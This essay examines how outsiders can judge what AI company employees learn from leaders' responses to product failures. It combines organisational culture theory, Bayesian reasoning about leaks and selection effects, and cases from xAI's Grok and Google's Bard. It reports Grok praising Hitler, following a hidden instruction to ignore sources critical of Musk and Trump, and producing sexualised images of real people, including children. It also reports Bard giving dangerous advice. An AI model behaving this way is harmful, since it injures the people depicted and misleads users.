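# Evidence on what AI lab employees learn from their leaders' reactions to failures

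## What staff can learn from a leader's reaction to a failure

When an AI product fails in public, the company's leaders have to explain the failure to customers, regulators and journalists. Employees hear these explanations too, and see whom the company blames, what it fixes and whether anyone senior seems to mind. They may infer from this what the company rewards, tolerates or punishes. Outsiders who want to know how carefully an AI company works would like to know what its employees inferred, but they have mostly fragments: leaked messages, recordings of meetings, public posts, resignations, lawsuits and anonymous surveys.

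A case from July 2025 illustrates the difficulty. Over a holiday weekend, Elon Musk's AI company xAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions) of Grok, its chatbot on Musk's social network X. By Tuesday, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" and recommending Adolf Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*. xAI removed the new instruction the same day, and a post from Grok's account said "inappropriate posts" would be taken down. Musk seemed unbothered and joked that there is "never a dull moment on this platform", as Fox Business' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, goes on antisemitic tirade* reported. But on Saturday xAI wrote that "we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*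 (2025). Meanwhile, xAI workers were arguing about the episode on the company's internal Slack, in messages that later leaked.

The public statements fit more than one reading, so one xAI employee could have concluded that management meant the apology, while another concluded that the joke was sincere and the apology was for the newspapers.

### Reacting and learning

A *leadership reaction* is what the people who run a company say or do about a failure, in public or to staff, such as Musk's joke or the removal of the instruction. A *staff reaction* is what employees say or do soon after the failure or their leaders' response to it. *Staff learning* is a lasting change in how employees work or in what they believe their company rewards, tolerates or punishes.

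How strongly employees react doesn't show how much they have learned. An engineer who rages on Slack in July may run exactly the same tests in September, having learned little. Another may post nothing but stop raising doubts about launch dates from then on. That engineer has learned a good deal, though outsiders won't see the change.

*Safety culture* is the set of shared assumptions and habits that decide how an organisation treats risk when no rule settles the matter. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, after the Chernobyl accident. The group's fuller account, IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), divides the concept into the framework that management sets and the attitude of staff at every level in responding to it. The group conceded that such attitudes are intangible, but argued that they produce tangible signs, which assessors should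 use to test the underlying attitudes. It also expected anyone who read its list of good practices to say that they already followed them all.

### Why a crisis is a good teacher

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, gave the best-known account of how a leader's behaviour becomes a group's habit. In *Organizational Culture*, Schein (1990) gives the example of a group member who attacks the leader. The leader hits back, the others keep quiet or approve, and the attacker apologises. Because everyone is watching and tense, the exchange creates a norm that members of this group do not attack the leader. If this happens repeatedly, the norm becomes a belief and eventually an unstated assumption. If the leader and the group consistently respond some other way, a different norm forms.

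Schein's *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010) argues that crises frighten people, that strong emotion makes learning more intense, and that people hold on to whatever relieved their anxiety. What they learn can last well after it stops being useful. One company in the book nearly went bankrupt making over-engineered, expensive products and saved itself with a cheaper, lower-quality one. Years later, when customers wanted an expensive, high-quality product, the company could not bring itself to make one.

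The example closest to the Grok case concerns a bank president who told subordinates to think for themselves. At a meeting of the whole staff, one of them tried to be assertive and made some silly errors in a presentation, and the president laughed at him. The president apologized, but by Schein's account the others who saw the incident still concluded that he had never been serious about delegating. xAI's staff also saw a joke followed by an apology. But Schein had worked with the president and could find out how the subordinates interpreted the incident. Without that kind of access to xAI, the resemblance is only a reason to ask what its staff concluded.

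Lenient reactions are no easier to interpret. Schein retells a story in which Tom Watson Jr. of IBM supposedly told a young executive who had just lost several million dollars that the company had spent the money educating him. Schein takes it as a sign of Watson's concern for people, but another employee might equally have concluded that expensive mistakes carry no penalty. Schein warns that the lesson of a company story is unclear to anyone who does not know the assumptions behind it.

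Schein lists reactions to crises as only one of the main ways leaders convey their priorities. Leaders also convey them through what they measure and pay attention to, the example they set, how they hand out rewards and status, and whom they hire, promote and push out. Schein thinks that over the long run, employees judge a leader's day-to-day behaviour by whether promotions match it. At a company the book calls Alpha Power, workers could halt a job they thought unsafe, and they and their supervisors earned rewards for safe behaviour. But middle managers believed their own careers depended more on output, which left the supervisors caught between safety and output. An AI company's apology for a bad launch could likewise lose its effect if the next promotions contradict it.

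Schein's evidence comes mostly from what he saw while consulting for clients. It is detailed, but it includes no control groups or any measure of how often a leader's outburst changes anything. In 1990 he described the field as still looking for hypotheses rather than testing them. His theory makes it plausible that staff learn from reactions to failures, but it does not establish what a particular workforce learned from a particular reaction.

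### What shows from outside

Schein divides culture into three levels. Artifacts are whatever an observer can see or hear, such as the office layout, the way people address each other, and the annual report. At an AI company, they also include a published system prompt or a leaked chat thread. Values are what the organisation and its members say they stand for. Underlying assumptions are the beliefs that members take for granted, usually without being aware of them. These assumptions have the most influence on how people behave.

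Artifacts are easy to collect but hard to interpret correctly. Schein describes a technology company, disguised as "Action Company", where people constantly confronted and fought each other in meetings because they assumed that argument was the only way to find out whether an idea was any good. They also assumed that they were a family who would protect anyone whose idea turned out badly. To a visitor, the fighting would have looked like serious internal conflict. An angry Slack thread at an AI company could likewise mean that staff have lost faith in their leaders or that they feel safe enough to shout at them.

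Many AI companies also state their values in published safety frameworks, which set out how they intend to manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of these frameworks, and eight companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. Google DeepMind scored 10% and Anthropic 50%. Anthropic scored 90% on reporting channels, partly because it promises that staff can report breaches of its policy anonymously and that it will protect them from retaliation. These grades measure what companies have written down. A company with a thin framework may still have careful engineers, and staff may be afraid to use even a well-drafted reporting channel.

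Underlying assumptions are the hardest to uncover because the people who hold them do not notice them, so even an honest employee may leave them out when asked directly. Schein's method is to look for behaviour that contradicts the stated values, then discuss the contradiction with insiders who want to understand it until both sides find an explanation that makes sense to them. A reporter who has only a dozen screenshots cannot use this method. The IAEA's advisers were more hopeful about inferring assumptions from visible signs, but they had in mind organisations that would agree to be examined.

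### Why employees may say nothing

Employees keep much of what they think to themselves. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries, and 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a boss. As reasons, 30% mentioned fear of a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% damage to working relationships, 22.5% retaliation or punishment, and 25% a belief that speaking up would change nothing. Several had come to that belief by watching what happened to others. One woman in financial services kept her complaint to herself because she knew the boss had brushed off a colleague who spoke up. The sample was small and came from part-time MBA classes at one university, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI companies. But 26 of the 34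 believed colleagues shared their discomfort about the same issue, which suggests that a concern can be common in a workplace without leaving any evidence a journalist could find. *Sounds of Silence*, by Morrison and Milliken, attributes such collective silence partly to senior managers' own fear of negative feedback.

### Five claims of rising strength

Reports about life inside AI companies tend to slide from a modest claim to a much bolder one. It helps to pull the claims apart:

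1. Leaders said X.
2. Some staff reacted in way Y.
3. Y was common.
4. The leaders' reaction caused Y.
5. Staff changed how they work, and the change lasted.

Suppose a company's chatbot gives users dangerous advice about medicine doses, and the chief executive posts that "shipping beats worrying". Two days later a newspaper prints messages from an internal channel with 1,400 members. In them, nine engineers call the post a disgrace, and one of the nine writes that there is no point in doing safety reviews any more. The headline says that staff have given up on safety.

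If the messages are genuine, they show that some staff were angry. Only nine people out of 1,400 wrote them, and nobody outside the company knows how many of the rest agreed, disagreed or never opened the channel, so we can't tell whether the anger was common. We also can't tell what caused it. The company might have cancelled bonuses that week, or the same nine people might have been complaining about reviews since spring. Messages from before the post, or the reaction of a similar team that never saw it, could help separate the post's effect from these other causes.

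The remark about safety reviews is weak evidence that work changed, because one person made it on one bad day. It is quite possible that the reviews went on exactly as before. To check, a researcher could count the reviews engineers carried out in the following six months and the problems they found, and see whether managers acted on those problems.

The list runs from the weakest claim to the strongest, but a stronger claim can be true even if a weaker one is false. Staff can permanently change how they work without any reaction that outsiders notice. If the other 1,391 people in the channel read the post, said nothing and began to cut corners, the strongest claim on the list would be true, but the leaked messages would not be evidence for it.

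### The failures, and who counts as staff

The evidence about Google and xAI clusters around seven episodes.

- **February 2023:** In promotional material, Google's chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system.
- **February 2024:** The image generator in Google's Gemini produced historically false pictures of people, including racially diverse soldiers of Nazi Germany.
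- **May 2024:** AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of Google's search results, told users to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks.
- **February 2025:** Grok revealed an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, which an xAI engineer had added, according to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.
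- **May 2025:** Grok brought false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about other subjects.
- **July 2025:** Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler after xAI had told it, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported, not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.
- **Late 2025 into 2026:** Grok let X users undress and sexualise photographs of real people, and Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

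States are still suing over the sexualised images. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). New Mexico followed on 1 December, alleging that the images appeared despite repeated warnings about inadequate safeguards (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). xAI, now renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

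Virginia's complaint alleges that, for these companies, weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". Neither this complaint nor Oregon's is much of an independent check on the press, since both lean heavily on press investigations. Still, Schein makes a related point that a crisis is whatever founders and leaders perceive and define as one. If xAI's leaders thought the image tool was working more or less as intended, their staff saw an ordinary product decision rather than a response to a failure, though they may still have learned from it.

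"Staff" covers people in very different positions. Researchers develop and train the models, and engineers build the products and systems around them. At xAI, AI tutors write and rate the answers used to train Grok. Contractors, who work for a limited term or through an outside firm, often do similar tasks. NPR notes that OpenAI has hired many people in poorer countries, often for low wages, to remove toxic material from the text its models learn from. Schein would expect such groups to form their own subcultures, or perhaps no shared culture where people come and go quickly. How risky it is to speak up also differs. In interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 32.5% of interviewees gave personal characteristics such as low rank, short tenure or inexperience as a reason for keeping quiet.

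Staff in these groups can therefore learn different things from the same leadership reaction. After the South Africa episode, xAI blamed an unnamed employee who had bypassed its code review. An engineer with access to Grok's system prompt would take this as a warning against skipping review. An AI tutor without that access might find nothing relevant to the job, or might conclude that the company looks for a worker to blame when something breaks.

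## How far a reported employee reaction should change a belief

Suppose a reporter finds five AI tutors at xAI who concluded from the South Africa episode that the company looks for a worker to blame. A reader who thought few tutors believed this should now think the belief is somewhat more common. How much more common depends on how easily the newspaper could have obtained the same five quotations if hardly any other tutors agreed.

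### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Its simplest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability of one claim divided by the probability of its rival, so probabilities of 30% and 70% give odds of about 0.43. The *prior odds* are a reader's odds before seeing a piece of evidence, and the *posterior odds* are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds, so a ratio of 10 makes the odds ten times higher, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Bennett (2014) points out in *Process Tracing with Bayes* that evidence can fit a claim and still count against it if it fits the rival even better.

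Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend stating evidence in the form "source S stated X". Their example is a presidential adviser who tells an interviewer that a pension reform passed because the president persuaded the public. The adviser might well say the same thing if the president's chief of staff had in fact bribed the legislature, so the interviewer has learned only that the adviser said it. Likewise, someone who reads five critical remarks in a newspaper learns that the newspaper printed them.

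### An invented channel with 1,000 members

In an invented example, a company's internal channel has 1,000 members, and a news story quotes five who criticize the chief executive's response to a failure. Claim A is that 300 members are critical, and claim B is that only 30 are. A reader initially gives A a 30% chance and B the other 70%.

The story appears only if critics write quotable remarks, someone leaks them, and a journalist publishes them. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each given that the previous step has happened.

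| Step | Claim A (300 critics) | Claim B (30 critics) |
|---|---|---|
| Critics write enough quotable remarks | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Someone leaks them | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| A journalist publishes them | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| All three happen | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Thirty critics can easily supply five angry quotations, and only one person needs to leak them. The journalist sees the same five messages under either claim, so the chance of publication is the same and cancels out of the likelihood ratio.

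The five quotations have a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. This moves the odds of A from 0.43 to 0.51, and its probability from 30% to about 34%. Fairfield and Charman cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that the smallest shift people can reliably judge is about that from even odds to 5:4, a ratio of 1.25, which is larger than the shift here.

If a researcher instead draws 100 of the 1,000 names at random and everyone answers honestly, the expected number of critics is about 30 under A and three under B. Suppose 28 turn out to be critical. The chance of getting exactly that number under A is about 8%. Under B, the draw would have to include 28 of the only 30 critics in the channel, which has a chance of about 1 in 10^27. The likelihood ratio is therefore around 10^26 in favor of A, enough to outweigh any sensible prior for B.

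The remaining doubts are about the set-up. The sample may not have been random, or people may have been afraid to answer honestly. A and B may also both be wrong, since a channel with 250 critics would produce a result of 28 almost as often as one with 300.

The random sample is strong evidence mainly because nobody chose its members for their opinions, whereas the news story included its five people because they were critical. Even if the researcher had drawn only ten names and found three critics, the ratio would still be about 110, which is enough to raise the probability of A from 30% to 98%.

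### Selection effects

A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises because some opinions are more likely than others to be written down, leaked and published. The Monty Hall puzzle shows why readers have to allow for it. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. Door 1 still has a one-in-three chance of hiding the car, because the host was always going to open another door with a goat behind it, so door 2 now has a two-in-three chance. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) explains that the usual mistake is to consider what the host revealed but not the host's procedure for revealing it. A reporter looking for angry employees also follows a procedure, and it will find some at a company with 30 of them as well as at one with 300.

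People often miss this even when someone explains the procedure to them. In the experiments in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), participants estimated the average of six numbers between 50 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them every remaining number on their side of 100 and hid some or all of the others. Someone who guessed "above" and saw 130, 110, 130 and 150 should have realised that the two hidden numbers were below 100, and probably around 70, which makes the best estimate 110. A substantial fraction of participants instead averaged only the visible numbers, which in this example gives 130, although they had passed a test on how the computer chose what to show. An on-screen reminder about the hidden numbers cut the error by about half. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports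 strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game where players learned from other people's results.

A reader can calculate carefully and still be misled by taking the visible evidence at face value. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) proves that doing so can be correct reasoning for someone who believes that the choice of what to display had nothing to do with its content. For leaked messages, that belief is nearly always false. Selection can also favor positive reactions, as when a company's press office picks contented employees for a profile.

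### Ten outlets, one story

In February 2026, The Verge quoted two former xAI employees who said that staff had become disillusioned with the company's disregard for safety. Ha (2026), in *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?*, repeated their remarks in TechCrunch and credited The Verge, as did The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. A blog post, vibecodehq's *Half of xAI's Founding Team Has Quit*, then referred to sources who had spoken "to TechCrunch, The Verge, and The Decoder", though its reference list includes The Decoder's article and nothing from The Verge. Ha and The Decoder had no witnesses on safety beyond The Verge's two, but anyone who started from the blog would count three newsrooms with their own sources.

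In the invented example, suppose ten outlets carry the story of the five critics. The first report has a likelihood ratio of 1.19, which raises the probability of claim A from 30% to about 34%. The effect of a second report depends on how probable it is given the first. Once one newspaper has published the story, nine others will probably copy it whether the channel has 30 critics or 300, so the ratio for each copy is close to 1 and the probability of A stays at about 34%. Treating the ten reports as independent would wrongly raise it to about 70%. As Bennett puts it, a piece of evidence that another wholly determines has no further power to change a belief.

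A news outlet that finds its own employee sources adds witnesses, but they may not be independent of the earlier ones. They may have taken their opinion from the first article or from each other. Fairfield and Charman faced this problem in a study of a Chilean tax reform, when a former president and a finance ministry official gave matching explanations. They counted the two interviews as one piece of evidence, because such people talk to each other and would probably share an explanation even if it was wrong.

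Readers do eventually notice repetition. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops. Confidence rose over the first few posts and then levelled off when they all cited the same expert, but it kept rising when each cited a different one. After only a few posts, however, the two groups were about equally persuaded, even though participants could see the expert's name each time. The vibecodehq post credited The Verge's witnesses to three outlets, so its readers could not see that the accounts came from a single outlet.

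### Baselines and confounds

Even a complete and genuine set of messages can mislead if nobody knows the *baseline*, the usual level of complaints or departures at the company. If a channel gets forty angry messages every week, forty in the week after a bad launch are no sign of a reaction to it. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, similarly suggests counting reactions and tracking the counts over time when discussing a study of public horror at nuclear weapons, where the researcher first had to establish that the horror occurred and how widespread it was.

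The baseline can change when a company's headcount does. Business Insider reported that xAI laid off at least 500 workers in September 2025 and that membership of its Slack fell from more than 1,500 to about 900 within days. Suppose members posted 30 critical messages a week before the cuts and 27 a week after them (these counts are invented). The total would have fallen, but the rate would have risen from two per hundred members to three. Even the rate is hard to interpret, because the remaining members were not a random sample of the original group and had just watched colleagues lose their jobs.

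The layoffs are also a *confound*, another possible cause of the same reaction. Fairfield and Charman illustrate this with a glove found at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against its owner if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is the owner's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. Angry messages after a chief executive's joke are likewise weaker evidence about the joke if the company also cut a third of its staff that week.

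Causes often work together. The Decoder reports that some of those who left xAI in early 2026 used money from its merger with SpaceX to start companies, while Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring. An engineer could have been disgusted by Grok's images for months and left only once the merger made it affordable. Collier's *2019 Addendum To accompany David Collier's 2011 Process Tracing Article* (2019) warns that rival explanations don't always exclude one another. Fairfield and Charman propose rewriting them so that they do. Here, the rewritten explanations would be that the engineer left mostly over safety, mostly for money, or for both in roughly equal measure. An engineer's actual motives are harder to sort this way, as Fairfield and Charman more or less concede when they ask what "mostly" would mean.

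### Who is speaking, and what they stand to gain

A first-hand witness reports what they saw or did, while a second-hand witness passes on what others told them or what they suppose others think. An employee who says "my manager cancelled the test" is speaking first-hand, but if they add that "everyone here has given up", they are largely guessing about other people. Ha notes that at least one of The Verge's two witnesses had left xAI before the February departures began. That person could describe the company as it was before they left, but could know only second-hand why later leavers went. Each retelling can add error or exaggeration, which makes a report more likely to appear even if it is false and so moves its likelihood ratio closer to 1.

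First-hand witnesses may have reasons to slant their accounts. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025 for complaining that it was neglecting safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Kim benefits if a court believes him. He was fired in the same month as the mass layoffs, so it would help to know how many engineers who had never complained also lost their jobs.

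*Evidence against interest* is a statement that harms the interests of the person who makes it. People seldom volunteer damaging falsehoods about themselves, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio is small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company spokesperson says staff have full confidence in the leadership. The probability of hearing this might be 0.90 if it is true and 0.85 if it is false, a ratio of about 1.06. Now suppose the spokesperson admits that engineers skipped tests because the chief executive kept praising speed. The probability of hearing this might be only 0.02 if it is true, because spokespeople hardly ever say such things, but it might be 0.001 if it is false. The ratio is then 20, which makes the admission strong evidence even though it was unlikely to be made.

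An apparent admission may still serve the speaker. When xAI disclosed that an employee had bypassed its code review, it admitted that a control was weak, but it also placed the blame on someone other than its management. The disclosure is therefore better evidence that the control failed than that the employee acted alone.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists analyze evidence of this kind with *process tracing*, which uses details from within a single case to choose between explanations of it. Collier sets out four tests, two of which are particularly useful here.

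A *hoop test* is one that a claim must pass to remain plausible, though passing does little to confirm it. For example, someone might claim that engineers stopped raising objections to launches after the chief executive mocked a colleague who had raised one. This requires that engineers raised objections before. If complete review records show none in the previous year, the claim is probably false. Records showing many objections would be consistent with the claim, but also with competing explanations.

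A *smoking-gun test*, by contrast, strengthens a claim a lot if the claim passes and weakens it only a little if the claim fails. For the same claim, a smoking gun would be a message from a team leader, sent the day after the mockery, telling engineers to keep their objections to themselves because of what had just happened. Few people would write this if the claim were false. But most managers would be careful to say it aloud or only hint at it rather than write it down, so failing to find the message proves little. Even if it turned up, it would cover only one team, and later records would have to show whether the engineers complied and for how long.

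Collier's other two tests are the *straw in the wind*, which shifts a belief slightly in either direction, and the *doubly decisive* test, which confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Collier adds that the same clue can belong to different tests, depending on what the researcher assumes. For example, review records make a good hoop test only if engineers normally put their objections in writing.

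The tests' names roughly describe different pairs of probabilities. Bennett's example of a smoking gun is evidence with a 20% chance of turning up if an explanation is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Finding it raises the explanation's probability from 40% to 73%, while looking and not finding it lowers the probability only to 36%. The news story about the 1,000-member channel works like a hoop test. Its appearance raised the probability of claim A from 30% to 34%. Because the channel leaks so readily, the absence of a story would have been stronger evidence. It had a 5% chance under A and a 20% chance under B, so it would have lowered the probability of A to about 10%.

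Fairfield and Charman would drop names like "smoking gun", since the strength of evidence varies by degree. They also think Bennett's smoking gun, with a likelihood ratio of 4, is too weak for the name, and they suggest reserving "decisive" for ratios of about 1,000. Few leaked remarks about staff morale are likely to come close to 1,000.

### If the numbers are guesswork

The obvious objection is that nobody knows whether the chance of a story under claim B is 0.80 or 0.30. Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that someone may see the need to model how a report was produced and still not know the probabilities involved. Some methodologists, including Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen, argue that explicit numbers make process tracing look more precise than it is. Bennett replies that anyone who draws a conclusion from such evidence already relies on these probabilities, and that writing them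 down lets others see and challenge them.

Fairfield and Charman accept much of the objection. They found that giving a range instead of a single figure replaces one arbitrary choice with another, and that a full calculation for one tax reform ran longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases. They think the numbers are most useful for locating a disagreement, because two people who reach different conclusions can see which probability they disagree about.

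For the invented channel, that probability is the chance that any one critic leaks the messages to a reporter. Suppose each critic decides independently, and a story appears whenever at least one of them leaks. The table shows how the 30% prior for claim A changes as the chance of each critic leaking varies.

| Chance that each critic leaks | Story appears under A | Story appears under B | Likelihood ratio | A rises from 30% to |
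|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 3% | 8.8 | 79% |
| 1% | 95% | 26% | 3.7 | 61% |
| 5% | almost 100% | 79% | 1.3 | 35% |

The same five quotations can make claim A quite likely or barely change its probability, depending on how often the company leaks. A leak suggests that there are many people who might have talked if almost nobody at the company talks to reporters, but it suggests very little if the company leaks constantly. This reasoning assumes that leaks are independent, which is doubtful because one leak may encourage or frighten off the next, but the direction of the effect is clear. A researcher with only an afternoon would learn more by looking up how often the channel had leaked before than by finding a sixth critic.

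## Leaked chat messages and internal message boards

A real Slack channel at xAI closely resembles the invented one. In July 2025, the week Grok praised Hitler on X, Business Insider reported on messages from the channel, which had more than a thousand members who train the chatbot. Some called Grok's posts inexcusable or felt embarrassed by the company's response. Others defended the posts as part of working with an early technology. Messages on each side received dozens of emoji reactions, and one worker announced they were resigning. Business Insider interviewed one worker, and xAI did not comment.

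The defenders' messages are the more surprising ones to see in print, because contented employees have little reason to send screenshots to a reporter and their messages make duller copy. If the channel had held only two or three defenders, their messages would have been less likely to appear. A reporter who wanted a balanced story could have quoted just a few, but the emoji suggest that others agreed with them. It is therefore fairly probable that the tutors were divided, though nobody outside xAI can tell which side was larger.

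### Anger at Grok and judgement of its leaders

"Inexcusable" described what Grok had written. A tutor could hold that view and still approve of how management handled the episode, since xAI removed the faulty instruction on the day of the posts. The defence was also about the product, and someone who thinks early chatbots are bound to misbehave may have no opinion about Musk's jokes. Only messages that judge the leaders, such as those expressing embarrassment at the company's response, are relevant to what staff learn from a leader's reaction.

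How to read the criticism also depends on which response the critics had in mind. Fox Business reported that on 4 July, four days before the worst posts, Musk told users that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". The posts were followed by the short statement about taking posts down, the joke, and Musk's explanation, carried by CBS News, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The full apology came on Saturday, after Business Insider's story, so the leaked messages can't show how the tutors took it. It may have made an embarrassed tutor feel better, or the tutor may have thought four days was a long time to wait.

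Musk's explanation could also have meant different things to different staff. The tutors' ratings help determine how eager Grok is to please, so some tutors may have taken the remark as a criticism of their own work. According to Storyboard18, the apology instead blamed a system update, which sounds more like the engineers' responsibility. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, also stepped down that Wednesday without giving a reason, so a tutor's dark mood that evening could have had more than one cause.

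The channel was for tutors. Al-Sibai's *Fire in the Hole*, an article on xAI's later dismissal of several of the tutors' managers, describes a team of about 1,500 workers and contractors earning $35 to $65 an hour. The tutors' messages contain no evidence about the engineers, who may have argued about the same posts elsewhere or not at all. One engineer's view of safety at xAI became public through a lawsuit. In it, Devin Kim says the company fired him before a planned presentation on safety to its leaders, Bloomberg reported.

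### From the channel to the reporter

Several people's choices determine whether a message reaches an outsider, starting with the author's choice to write it. On Google's internal board Memegen, employees post and vote on satirical captioned images. WRAL's *Google to Tone Down Message Board After Employees Feud Over War*, a reprint of a 2024 New York Times article, explains that they post under their work user names. An employee deciding whether to mock the chief executive there has to consider that colleagues and managers can see who posted the image.

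Some employees are more willing to do this than others. Fortune (2017) reported that most people who posted on Memegen had historically been white men. That was long before Bard, and the mix may have changed, but it is still a good reason not to treat the board's users as a cross-section of the company. xAI's channel has a similar problem, because hourly contractors and permanent employees could both read it but had different things to lose by writing in it.

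Company rules also affect what employees post. In 2019, Google introduced guidelines against trolling, name-calling and politics on internal boards. By the 2024 US election it had restricted political posts, and employees responded with memes about the ban (Langley, 2024, *Googlers poke fun at a policy against making election memes*). If angry posts become rarer after a rule change, employees may be happier, or they may have moved their arguments to private group chats.

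The person who leaks messages, usually against company policy, decides which ones a reporter sees and where each screenshot begins and ends. A screenshot of one furious message can leave out the reply two lines below in which the author calms down. It also shows only the votes or emoji the message had when the screenshot was taken.

Reporters may also withhold more to protect a source. Emanuel Maiberg saw dozens of memes for 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* (2026) but printed none of the originals. 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* explains that Maiberg rebuilt each one on a public meme website because the exact images could have helped Google's management work out who had shared them. Maiberg had also heard, but could not confirm, that posts on Memegen, Google's internal meme board, had led to firings. The precaution is sensible, and the rebuilt memes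 keep most of the joke. But outsiders can't see the original files, the authors' names or the comments that Maiberg didn't describe, so they can't check whether the printed memes were typical of those Maiberg saw, or whether those were typical of the board.

### Bard on Memegen

The best-known Memegen leak followed the launch of Bard in February 2023. CNBC reported it first, and Computing's *Google employees criticise Sundar Pichai over bungled launch of Bard* summarizes it in full. Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the chatbot on a Monday, just before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. At Google's event in Paris on Wednesday, a presenter could not give a demonstration because a phone was missing. Meanwhile, astronomers had noticed the telescope mistake in Google's advertisement. The share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company,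 fell sharply.

Employees on Memegen called the announcement "rushed", "botched" and "un-Googley", which is company slang for conduct that falls short of what Google encourages in staff. The most widely quoted meme paired a serious picture of Pichai with the words "Dear Sundar, the Bard launch and the layoffs were rushed, botched, and myopic".

The layoffs were the roughly 12,000 job cuts that Alphabet had made in January. The meme used the same three adjectives for Bard and the layoffs, so it doesn't show how angry its author would have been about Bard alone. The votes for it are even harder to interpret, because some employees may have voted for it only over the layoffs and others only because Bard's telescope error embarrassed them.

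Other memes had the same two targets. In one, an employee proposed that Pichai and the leadership deserved a "Perf NI", the lowest grade in Google's staff appraisals, and accused them of being short-sighted in pursuing "sharpening focus". The quotation marks suggest that the employee was mocking management's phrase, and the quoted text doesn't mention Bard. HotHardware's *Google Employees Slam CEO For Rushed Dumpster Fire Reveal* describes others pointing out that the fall in the share price after Bard had wiped out the rise that followed the layoffs. In at least one highly rated meme, which was about Bard alone, an employee wrote that rushing the chatbot out "in a panic" had confirmed the market's fears about Google.

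These memes are also limited as evidence of what staff learn from a leader's reaction to a failure, because employees were criticising the decision to rush the launch, which came before the failure. None of the quoted memes concerns anything Pichai said or did about the telescope error afterwards. They are good evidence that some employees blamed the leadership for the mess, but almost no evidence of how employees took the leadership's response to it.

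Later retellings left out much of this detail. According to TechRadar's *Bard vibes*, the memes described the Paris event as "rushed, botched, and myopic", which omits that the complaint was also about the layoffs. The same article said that "Google's own employees" agreed Bard wasn't ready, and then that Google's "own engineers" mocked it, though the quoted memes don't show what jobs their authors did. HotHardware wrote that employees were starting to blame Pichai for the company's troubles. A statement like "Google employees criticised Pichai" is true if two of them did, but most readers will picture many more.

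### A plainer warning about Bard

A less famous message is better evidence about Bard itself, because it contains a specific request to leaders and doesn't mention layoffs. In February 2023 an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many of them agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation.

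In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, overruled a risk evaluation by members of Gennai's own team, who had found that Bard wasn't ready. Gennai instead describes adding to the reviewers' list of risks and passing the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who decided on a limited launch with extra safeguards. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards and called it an experiment.

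Bloomberg's reporters also saw screenshots in which employees who had tried Bard before its release called it "a pathological liar" and complained that it gave dangerous advice on landing a plane and scuba diving. These remarks are useful evidence about the chatbot, but they are weaker evidence of discontent than they look, because Google had asked employees to test Bard and finding faults was part of that job. Messages that testers wrote after learning Google would launch Bard anyway would be better evidence of discontent.

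Employees who worked on AI ethics told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile. If that belief lasted, it would count as staff learning, but they may not have learned it from Google's handling of Bard. More than a dozen current and former employees named an earlier turning point, the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team until the company pushed them out in 2020 and 2021. Google had also cut at least three people from its responsible AI team in the January layoffs, including its head of governance and programs. Not all employees shared the belief, and some thought that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

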